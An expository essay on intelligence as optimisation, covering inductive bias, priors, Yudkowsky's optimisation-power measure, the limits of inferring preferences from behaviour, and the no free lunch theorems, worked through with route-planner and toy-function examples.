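# Optimisation power, inductive bias and built-in values in general intelligence

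## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Many artificial intelligence researchers describe intelligence as a form of optimisation, meaning the ability to steer events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, whatever that standard is. In this sense a chess program, an engineer designing a bridge and natural selection all optimise, because each produces results that would almost never arise by chance.

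Part of the picture's appeal is that it doesn't refer to people. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence, 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) and complained that the dictionary and psychological definitions were black boxes with human parts inside. The AI researchers' definitions refer to goals, resources and search instead. Legg's own, written with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is typical. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

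If intelligence is skill at hitting targets, whatever they are, then an intelligent system might not need human values, a body, a goal of its own, or even prior assumptions about the world it works in. Learning theorists, who study mathematically when and why learning from data succeeds, have objected to some of these ideas, as have researchers in embodied cognition, who hold that thinking depends on having a living body. The two groups object to different ideas, and a small example helps keep the ideas separate.

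### The parts of a route planner

A phone's navigation app computes a fast route to whatever address someone types in. The same program works whether the address is an airport, a dentist's surgery or a lay-by.

Computer scientists would call the app's central routine an optimisation algorithm. Flint (2020) explains in *The ground of optimization* that such an algorithm outputs an exact or approximate solution to a problem defined by an objective function to maximise or minimise and a feasible region to search. For the route planner, the objective function is the travel time in minutes, and the feasible region is the set of routes that the streets and traffic laws allow.

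In the debate about intelligence, *optimiser* has a wider sense. It means a process that, from many starting points, reliably brings about outcomes ranked high in some ordering, called the *preference ordering*. The app brings about very little on its own, so the optimiser here is the app together with a driver who obeys it. Together they get the car to the dentist's from anywhere in the city, even if a bridge closes or the driver misses a turning. The preference ordering here ranks arriving early above arriving late, and arriving late above not arriving. The definition does not require the app to want anything.

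As a rough test, it is useful to think of a process in this way when its outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. In the 2026 revision of a reference entry, also titled *Optimization*, Yudkowsky points out that someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict Carlsen's victory far more easily than his next move. The opposite is true of a ball rolling down a complicated mountainside. To find out where it stops, one has to trace its path down the slopes, because one cannot assume that it will avoid the pits along the way. The car resembles Carlsen in this respect, since a friend who knows only the address can say where it will be in an hour but may have no idea which streets it will take. Yudkowsky also measures such feats in bits, based on how rarely chance would do as well.

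Besides searching, the app has to learn, because travel times change and it must forecast them from past trips. Suppose its records show that crossing the river at eight o'clock took 20 minutes on each of the last three Mondays. A natural forecast for next Monday is 20 minutes. But another rule fits the records just as well: the crossing takes 20 minutes on those three dates and 50 minutes on all others. The app therefore cannot choose between the two rules from the records alone.

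*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over another that fits the observed data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes it as the structural assumptions that any inference from seen to unseen data depends on, since deductive logic forces no relationship between the two. The term does not imply unfairness, and the assumptions need not have been written down. If the app logs the hour of each trip but not the weather, it will never discover a rule about rain. Leaving out the weather is an inductive bias, just as an explicit instruction would be.

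A *prior* is an inductive bias written as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before the data are seen. Say the programmers give a probability of 0.9 to the rule "20 minutes every Monday" and 0.001 to the rule with the three special dates, with the remainder spread over other rules. Each of the two rules predicted all three observations with certainty. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies each prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicted the data, so it leaves their ratio where it was:

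$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1} = 900.$$

The ordinary rule was 900 times as probable as the odd one before the three Mondays and still was afterwards, so the preference for it comes entirely from the prior. Statisticians who avoid priors still introduce a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a frequentist, who tests hypotheses against data without first assigning them probabilities, supplies the bias gradually, by choosing which hypothesis to test next.

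Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens and so defines what training pushes the learner to maximise. For the route planner, the reward could be minus one for every minute until the car reaches the address. A *value function* is the learner's own estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation.

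Reward and value can favour different choices. Suppose a car leaving the station can take the high street, which reaches the market square in 2 minutes with another 20 to go, or drive 6 minutes to the ring road, with another 9 to go. The high street has the better reward on the next stretch, at −2 against −6. But an accurate value function assigns −20 to the market square and −9 to the ring-road junction. The totals are −22 for the high street and −15 for the ring road, so a planner that uses its value function takes the ring road.

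A value function can be mistaken, and experience can correct it. The reward function is the standard for judging whether the value function is mistaken, which is one reason to keep the reward function out of the learner's reach. Sutton and Barto, in the teaching slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. When people ask whether a machine shares "human values", they mean values in the moral sense, the things people care about. A table of expected minutes is a value function but not a value in that sense.

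A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means to another goal. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. When a navigation app plans a route to the airport, reaching the ring road is instrumental and reaching the airport is the app's final goal. For the passenger, reaching the airport is also instrumental, because it is a means of catching a flight.

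The app's final goal is also ambiguous. We could say that it changes with every trip, or that it is always "reach whatever address is in the box". Legg and Hutter note the same ambiguity in trained animals. An animal that works for treats has a fixed goal in the narrow sense, which is to get more treats, but its goal is flexible in a broader sense, because the trainer decides which trick or puzzle earns one. Both descriptions are correct, and a good deal of disagreement about whether machines have goals "of their own" comes from switching between them.

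### Five claims that sound like one

Somebody who says that intelligence is pure optimisation, separable from everything else, may have any of these claims in mind:

- An optimiser can have no inductive bias at all.
- An optimiser can have no inductive bias specific to a domain, meaning one field of problems such as road traffic or chess.
- An optimiser can have no goal.
- An optimiser's goal can come from outside it.
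- An optimiser's goal need not resemble a human goal, and the optimiser need not have a body.

The claims are easy to confuse because the route planner seems to illustrate all of them. It accepts any destination, has no feelings about the destination, and runs on a server. Small changes to the app show how much the claims differ.

The navigation app gets its goal from the user, who types in an address. But it has many built-in assumptions about roads, such as that streets stay where they are, that rush hour returns every weekday, and that a lorry is slower uphill. These are inductive biases specific to traffic, and they are equally useful whether the user is going to the airport or a lay-by. We therefore can't infer from a system's openness about goals that it is free of bias.

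In the reverse arrangement, an engineer removes the address box and permanently fixes the destination at one depot. The engineer also deletes the assumptions about traffic, leaving a learner that has only a general preference for simple patterns and must find out about rush hour from the records. This planner has a fixed goal and no bias specific to roads, but its preference for simple patterns is still an inductive bias. Someone could therefore accept the idea of a learner with no domain-specific bias while rejecting the idea of a learner with no bias at all. The reverse combination is impossible, because a learner without any bias would have none about roads either. This is the only place where the five claims are not fully independent.

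The navigation app illustrates the difference between having no goal and having a goal that comes from outside. Before anyone types an address, the app has a map and a set of forecasts but no way to rank one route above another, so it produces no route. Typing an address supplies the ranking. If nothing can optimise without a goal, it is still an open question whether the goal has to come from inside the system. The fact that a user can easily supply an address is also no evidence that the app could do anything useful without one.

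Where a goal comes from is also separate from whether it resembles human goals. A user can ask for a tour of every roundabout in the county in alphabetical order, which is an external goal that hardly any human has. Or the designers can build in a permanent preference for the pretty routes that most drivers enjoy, making the goal both internal and typically human.

The claim about human-like goals and bodies also combines two things that can occur separately. *Embodiment* means having a body through which a system senses, acts and, in living things, keeps itself alive. A delivery robot that must return to its charger before the battery runs out has a body and something loosely like a need, but it might still be carrying parcels round those roundabouts. The app on the server has no such body and relies on the driver to see and act, yet it can serve the most ordinary human errand.

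These variations show only that the claims differ in meaning. A route planner is a narrow device, so a critic can accept everything said about it and still hold that a system able to learn almost anything, as people do, could not be separated into the same parts.

### Who has pressed which claim

Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the best-known defenders of the optimisation picture, and have argued mainly for its claims about generality and goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which emphasises success beyond any single domain. In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), he writes that powerful optimisers need not share the same preference ordering. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he warns against treating AIs as a natural class like humans, and writes that two AI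 designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

Legg and Hutter want a definition of intelligence that is not limited to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware, and they use a reward signal to convey the goal to the agent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

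These writers support the most extreme claims less than their critics sometimes suppose. Yudkowsky measures optimisation relative to a preference ordering, so under his definition a process with no ordering has no measurable power. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without any objective, but they add that its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequence. On learning without any bias, Yudkowsky cites the no free lunch theorems, which show that all learners do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He reads them as ruling out cognition in a world of maximum disorder.

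The learning theorists' objection concerns inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues maintain that any method that makes meaningful predictions must start with an inductive bias that did not come from the data. They favour a very general one, a preference for short computer programs. Hutter co-wrote both that paper and *Universal Intelligence*. The two positions are consistent, because a learner could need an initial bias and still have any goal.

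Researchers on the embodied side object to separating intelligence from goals and bodies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis and against treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent, as classical decision theory usually does. The paper argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms because both served survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Learning theorists need not agree with any of this, and embodied-cognition researchers could fully accept the no free lunch theorems but consider them irrelevant.

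## How optimisation power is measured

In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky measures an optimiser's power by how improbable its results would be without it. The calculation needs the outcome, a preference ordering and a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes without optimisation.

To find the optimisation power of an outcome, take every outcome that ranks at least as high, add up their baseline probabilities, and take minus the logarithm to base 2 of the total. In symbols, if $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$, the power shown by achieving $x$ is

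$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y),$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. The answer comes in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives a small case. If someone achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, the total probability is 1/4, and the power is 2 bits.

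The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare. Logarithms also let us add the bits of independent successes. A 2-bit success and a 3-bit success have a joint chance of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

### Changing the ordering and the baseline

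Suppose a driver passes 30 junctions on the way to the dentist and can turn left or right at each. There are $2^{30}$ possible routes, or about 1.07 billion. The ordering ranks faster routes above slower ones and puts routes that never arrive at the bottom. For the baseline, imagine a driver who tosses a fair coin at every junction, which makes all the routes equally likely. With the help of the navigation app, our driver takes the 1,000th fastest. The power is

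$$-\log_2 \frac{1000}{2^{30}} = 30 - 9.97 \approx 20 \text{ bits},$$

or roughly a one-in-a-million success.

We can keep the route and the coin but rank the routes by scenery. If a quarter of all routes are at least as scenic as this one, the drive has 2 bits of optimisation power. If we rank slow routes above fast ones, almost every route ranks at least as high as this one, and the optimisation power falls to about a millionth of a bit.

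The baseline matters just as much. A real driver without the app would follow the road signs. If the signs lead to one of the 1,000 fastest routes one time in eight, the driver with the app has shown only 3 bits of optimisation power, and most of the original 20 came from using a driver who tosses a coin as the baseline.

A process with no ordering has no measurable power, because the formula adds up the outcomes "at least as good" as the one achieved, and without an ordering there is no such set. By contrast, someone who ranks all routes equally does have an ordering, and every route scores zero bits. A circular ranking also provides no usable ordering. In his earlier essay *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene variant A that outcompetes B, which outcompetes C, which outcompetes A. He concludes that we cannot interpret a population going round this cycle as optimising.

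But the formula assumes little about what is inside an optimiser. It does not require the optimiser to store the ordering, or the ordering to resemble a human one. We scored the drive for scenery even though neither the driver nor the app had considered it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of a container of gas. If we rank its states by entropy, a measure of disorder, the gas reliably moves up the ranking as it mixes, although no part of it controls the process. Some readers will take this as a reason to want a stricter definition of an optimiser.

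A more recent definition also depends on a target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a function that takes a target, an initial probability distribution and a power level. At zero power it leaves the distribution unchanged, and as the power grows it concentrates probability on outcomes that score highly on the target. Power is set in advance here, whereas Yudkowsky calculates it afterwards, but raising it has no definite effect unless a target is specified.

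### Preferences too disordered to satisfy

Yudkowsky also argues that some preferences would defeat any optimiser. He imagines a switch whose position nobody knows and which decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of disorder from the world. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the bit has to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. We don't mind this, because we care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon.

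An agent with maximally disordered preferences would care about everything, down to the exact state of each photon, and its preferences would follow no pattern. It could not move the disorder into something it didn't care about, so it could not expect to gain by setting the switch. Yudkowsky compares an optimiser's need for some order in its preferences to a learner's need for some order in the world, which is how he reads the no free lunch theorems.

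This is a sketch rather than a theorem. It concerns what an agent can reliably achieve, since the formula would still give a number for any outcome such an agent reached by chance.

### Effort, the size of the space and the size of the gain

Critics soon noticed that the formula has no term for time, trials or resources. In a comment on *Optimization*, one reader objected that the "best" algorithm would then usually be an exhaustive search. A program that checks all 1.07 billion routes will find the fastest and score 30 bits, ten more than the app, however long the search takes.

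A defender of the measure can answer that a late arrival is a bad outcome. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum discussion, one participant argues that the measure already includes resource limits, because it scores what a system brings about. If someone is going to smash a machine in a year and it spends the year searching, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This argument works for a particular machine with a particular power supply and deadline. But computer scientists often want to compare algorithms apart from the hardware, and the measure does not provide a score for that.

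Yudkowsky divides optimisation power by the resources used, and so calls intelligence *efficient* optimisation. By that standard he considers evolution stupid, since human engineers use far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) includes resource use from the start by defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. It stresses that value exists only relative to a goal.

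*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) compares search effort directly. It defines search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the effort a random walk needs to reach the goal divided by the effort the organism uses. We can apply the idea to the drive by counting the routes examined. A program that samples routes at random needs an average of about 1.07 million tries to find one of the best 1,000. If the app examines 1,000 routes, the ratio is about 1,070 and its efficiency is about 3. The random sampler scores 0, although both achieve at least 20 bits of optimisation. Chis-Ciure and Levin modelled amoebas moving along chemical gradients and flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium, and found that a random walk would take from 200 to $10^{21}$ times as much effort. They chose assumptions meant to underestimate the organisms. Still, the larger figure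 reflects the inefficiency of the random walk as much as the ability of the worm.

The baseline is also a problem when there are many possible outcomes. Setting a dial to zero takes about 10 bits if the dial has 1,000 equally likely positions and about 20 bits if it has a million, even though the dial is no harder to turn. Bits also don't measure how hard it is to find an answer. A participant in the 2012 discussion compares subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true, a problem for which no generally fast method is known. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, in which case both count for the same number of bits.

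A more realistic baseline helps with the dial. If nobody would ever have turned it past 1,000, the other positions have almost no baseline probability and add almost nothing. However, someone has to decide what would have happened without the optimiser. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that this is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that captures the difference already contains most of what we wanted to learn from the measure. Another commenter worries that anyone who understands an optimiser completely will not be surprised by anything it does, so it would seem to have no power. The reply is that the baseline describes what we would expect *if* there were no optimiser, whether or not we know there is one. This reply works, but someone still has to imagine the world without the optimiser.

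Another complaint is that the formula uses a solution's rank and not the size of the gain. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Other participants reply that the small gain is due to the problem, since no optimiser can gain much if half of all solutions are already 99% as good as possible.

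The obvious fix is to replace the ranking with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the agent's power either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then taking the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. Achieving the best gives $-\log_2(10/19)$, or 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus a million raises this to 1.58 bits, even though that outcome cannot happen. The paper also considers a method of John Wentworth's, which converts utilities into code lengths, but with that method doubling the utilities doubles the bits. The paper ends without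 finding a satisfactory measure.

When outcomes are uncertain, it is hard to measure optimisation power without giving them numerical values. If one driver has an even chance of the best or the third-best route and another is sure of the second-best, a ranking of routes doesn't settle who did better. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes this point, and adds that someone must also choose when to inspect the outcome. Yudkowsky had suggested ranking plans by expected utility and counting how many do at least as well as the chosen one. *PreDCA*, a 2022 overview of a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, uses a similar measure: minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy (a rule for acting in every situation) does at least as well as the agent's own. The size of a gain then affects which policies count as better, though the final score is still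 based on rank.

### Reading an ordering off behaviour

We knew the ordering in all these examples. An observer who sees only behaviour has to infer it, and a careless observer will see optimisers where there are none. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string. The result shows 30 bits of optimisation power relative to an ordering that ranks that string first.

Yudkowsky's safeguard is to count the bits needed to describe the preference ordering. We should credit a system with preferences only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is shortens our description of what it does. Specifying the string takes about 30 bits, which cancels the coin's 30 bits of power. Kosoy similarly subtracts the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This prevents a table from counting as a powerful optimiser just for being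 exactly the table it is.

The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that without a narrow enough prior over preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimisation. He added that this does not seem to be much of a problem in practice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed why it is a problem in principle, at least when the agent makes mistakes.

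They study inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They split the agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

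Suppose a commuter can walk, take the bus or drive, and always drives. Here are five explanations, with the reward she gets from each option.

| How she chooses | Walk | Bus | Drive | What would serve her best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Drives regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of the three |
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | Driving |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | Walking or the bus |
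| Takes what seems best, but underrates walking by 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Walking |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then chooses as in the line above | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | The bus |

All five explanations predict that she drives, so watching her for another year will not help us choose between them. Hiding the car keys will not help either, because if she then walks, we can extend each explanation to cover days without a car. The ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues.

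Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor would normally suggest, does not reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But given the policy, a few lines of code produce the first three explanations in the table: a planner that ignores reward, one that maximises a reward for following the policy, and one that minimises the negative of that reward. These "degenerate" pairs are therefore always close to the simplest. Reversing the signs in both planner and reward also takes very little code, so a pair with the person's true reward is about as simple as one with the opposite reward.

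Both results depend on using a reasonable programming language. In a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, that pair would have the shortest description, but the language's designer would already have had to know which pair was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would recognise as correct is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a correct pair must specify how strong each human bias is, including why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than for wine, and that cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as irrational. Both points suggest that the correct pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people's behaviour comes from something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them. The conjecture would then be false,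 although the reversed pair would still be only a few lines longer than the correct one.

### What the observer has to add

People guess each other's wishes, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

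Machine learning researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, if the commuter drives on 80 mornings in 100, walks on 10 and takes the bus on 10, driving must be worth $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, more to her than either alternative. This inference can be wrong if the assumption is false. For example, if she drives because she always overestimates the rain, we would wrongly conclude that she dislikes walking.

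*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a correct planner, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. For example, giving a driver 5 points for entering the market square and taking them back on leaving would not change which route the driver chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a convention to pick one reward from each family of rewards that differ only by such a potential, and warns that the result may not be the agent's real reward if the model of behaviour is wrong. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world. Our commuter may drive because she thinks the bus no longer runs.

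*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and using those examples to learn how to infer reward from behaviour. We could pay the commuter to reach the office as cheaply as possible, note her mistakes, and allow for them when we infer her preferences from her free choices. This replaces a guess about her planner with evidence, but it assumes that she makes the same sort of mistakes in both settings.

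An observer can sometimes judge optimisation without knowing the optimiser's full preference ordering. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with flexible cables that carry huge currents and superconduct at high temperatures. If we assumed only that the aliens wanted to move electricity, we could recognise the cables as an extremely good solution without knowing what the electricity was for.

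## Why a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise

An observer who infers someone's preferences from behaviour has to add assumptions that the behaviour does not contain. All learning from data has this problem. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740) that however often we have seen two things occur together, we have no reason to infer anything about cases we have not seen. Bread has nourished people every day so far, but it does not follow that it will nourish them tomorrow. Defending such inferences on the grounds that they have usually worked is circular, because expecting them to go on working is itself an inference from the past to the future.

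Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea from Hume to Tom Mitchell, Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert, who made it steadily more rigorous between 1980 and 1996. Mitchell's 1980 argument concerns a program that learns a category from examples. The program starts with every hypothesis it can express, removes those that conflict with the examples, and answers a new question only if the remaining hypotheses agree.

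Suppose a program with no inductive bias has to learn which of five bridges flood in heavy rain. If it can represent any set of bridges, it starts with $2^5 = 32$ hypotheses, and records for four of the bridges rule out 30 of them. The remaining two both match the records, but in one the fifth bridge floods and in the other it doesn't. A vote between them is tied, so the program can only repeat its data and can't predict whether the fifth bridge will flood.

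Now suppose the program's language can express only hypotheses of the form "the $k$ oldest bridges flood". There are six of these, one for each $k$ from 0 to 5. If the records show that the oldest and third-oldest bridges flood, the program can conclude that the second-oldest floods too. It can do so only because its language is restricted. This restriction is an inductive bias, and nothing in the records supports it. It may also be wrong. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) points out that a learner with a fixed language may be unable to describe the right concept, and therefore unable to learn it. If flooding depends on the height of the riverbank, no amount of data will lead this program to the truth.

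### Counting the functions that still fit

Ebtekar and colleagues give a general version of the argument that needs only counting. There are $k^n$ functions that assign one of $k$ outputs to each of $n$ inputs. Once a learner has seen the outputs for $m$ inputs, $k^{n-m}$ of these functions still fit, because each unseen input could have any of the $k$ outputs. If we fix the output for one unseen input, $n-m-1$ inputs remain free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the functions that still fit give that output. This number is the same whichever output we choose, so each possible output is given by $1/k$ of the functions that still fit.

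In one example, a function $f$ has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit the three observations. Of these, about 15 quintillion ($19^{15}$) give $f(0)=0$, and exactly as many give each of the other 18 possible values.

Most people would guess 0, because the function $f_1(x) = x$ fits. But so does

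$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

since the added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. (Arithmetic here wraps round at 19, as hours do at 12 on a clock.) This function gives $f_2(0) = 9$.

A learner can narrow things down by considering only some of the functions. The table shows the effect of four choices.

| Functions considered | How many | How many fit the data | Predictions for $f(0)$ |
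|---|---:|---:|---|
| All functions | $19^{19}$ | $19^{16}$ | Every value, equally often |
| Polynomials of degree up to 3 | 130,321 | 19 | Every value, once each |
| Straight lines, $a_1x + a_0$ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

Restricting the learner from all functions to the polynomials cuts the number of candidates from about $2 \times 10^{24}$ to 130,321, but does not help it predict $f(0)$. The 19 polynomials that fit are $x$ plus some multiple of the product above, and each gives a different value at 0. The learner would need a fourth observation before it could predict anything.

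The two classes of 361 functions do give definite predictions, but they conflict. Statistical learning theory favours small classes because a small class is unlikely to fit the data by accident, but it doesn't identify which small class contains a good approximation to the truth. If we set aside our liking for straight lines, the two classes are in the same position, even though the last class in the table looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from $f_2$ after seeing the data. Straight lines do well if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for the other class. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule in general either. It works very badly for the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

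A statistician might avoid favouritism by giving every function the same prior probability. After the three observations, Bayes' rule removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the rest equally probable. The probability that $f(0)=0$ is then $19^{15}/19^{16}$, or 1/19, the same as before she saw any data. Trial and error without a prior is no better. Suppose she draws functions at random from those that fit and tests each one on five further inputs. She will need about 2.5 million draws ($19^5$) on average before one passes, and its values at the remaining 11 inputs will still be random.

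Even "the same probability" is ambiguous. We can give each of the 16 patterns of four bits a probability of 1/16, and then after 111 the fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Or we can give equal probability to each possible *number* of ones, from none to four, and divide it equally among the patterns with that number. Then 1111 has a probability of 1/5, but 1110 has a probability of only 1/20, because four patterns have exactly three ones. After 111, another 1 is therefore four times as probable as a 0.

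The philosopher Gerhard Schurz recommends a prior that is uniform over frequencies. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that statistical physics assigns equal probability to patterns, and that thousands of experiments support it. Whoever is right about physics, the prior over frequencies looks neutral but is an inductive bias. It favours sequences that repeat themselves, which is why a learner who starts with it can learn.

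### Wolpert's theorem for learning

The best-known form of the result is in Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms A and B, there are as many target functions on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does. More exactly, let $f$ be the function to learn, $m$ the number of training examples and $C$ the error on inputs outside the training set. Then the sum over all possible functions

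$$\sum_f P(C \mid f, m)$$

is the same for every learning algorithm.

The theorem applies when the sets of inputs and outputs are finite and every function counts equally in the sum. The training data may contain noise, but they must not depend on the function's values at inputs outside the training set.

We also have to measure error only on unseen inputs, because otherwise memorisation would count as learning. In the 19-element example, a learner that memorises its three observations and guesses elsewhere is right about 20% of the time across all 19 inputs, while one that ignores the data and always guesses is right about 5% of the time. On the 16 unseen inputs, both are right about 5% of the time. Critics have objected that in practice a learner often meets the same cases again, so error on unseen inputs alone is of limited interest. Wolpert regards this measure as neither right nor wrong,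 and uses it to separate recall from generalisation.

The last condition is that every wrong answer counts the same. Wolpert (1995) notes that the theorem can fail for other ways of scoring mistakes, such as squared error. If all 19 outputs are equally likely, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. So some algorithms do better than others here without any assumption about the target. This advantage comes from guessing near the middle of the range and doesn't depend on the data.

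Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the method that predicts the set-aside part best. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. According to the theorem, anti-cross-validation wins on as many target functions as cross-validation does.

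Wolpert illustrates this with two very simple methods. One predicts that whichever value, 0 or 1, was more common in the training data will occur everywhere else, and the other predicts the less common value. If the target function is constant, cross-validation picks the first method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. But if a road was clear on every recorded date and is jammed on every other date, cross-validation still picks the first method, and every prediction is wrong. Such a road seems absurd to us, but the theorem gives it the same weight as a road that is always clear.

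### The theorem for search

A learner has to predict the answer for a case it has not examined, whereas a search method can examine the case and only has to choose where to look next. One might therefore expect some search methods to be better than others on every problem. For example, moving uphill seems like a better way to find the highest point of an unknown landscape than moving downhill.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that on average it does not. They consider a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite set of costs. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has already tried, together with their costs, and chooses a new one. After $m$ tries it has a list of costs, $d_m^y$. Their theorem is that for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

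$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum is over all possible ways of assigning costs to candidates. Any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the lowest cost found so far, therefore has the same average for both. Uphill, downhill and random search all tie.

A counting argument explains why a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise. Among all the cost functions that agree with the results a searcher has seen so far, each possible cost occurs equally often at every untried candidate. The searcher therefore has no reason, based on those results, to try one candidate rather than another.

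Wolpert and Macready's theorem counts only distinct tries. Many real programs don't keep track of the candidates they have examined, so they examine some twice, and they would do worse than others for that reason alone if repeats counted. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that this restriction in search corresponds to testing a learner only on unseen inputs. The theorem also leaves out computing time, so it does not imply that all methods run equally fast.

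### What blind trial can achieve

The theorem shows that no method does better than blind trial when we average over all problems. Search is not hopeless, though, because blind trial does optimise.

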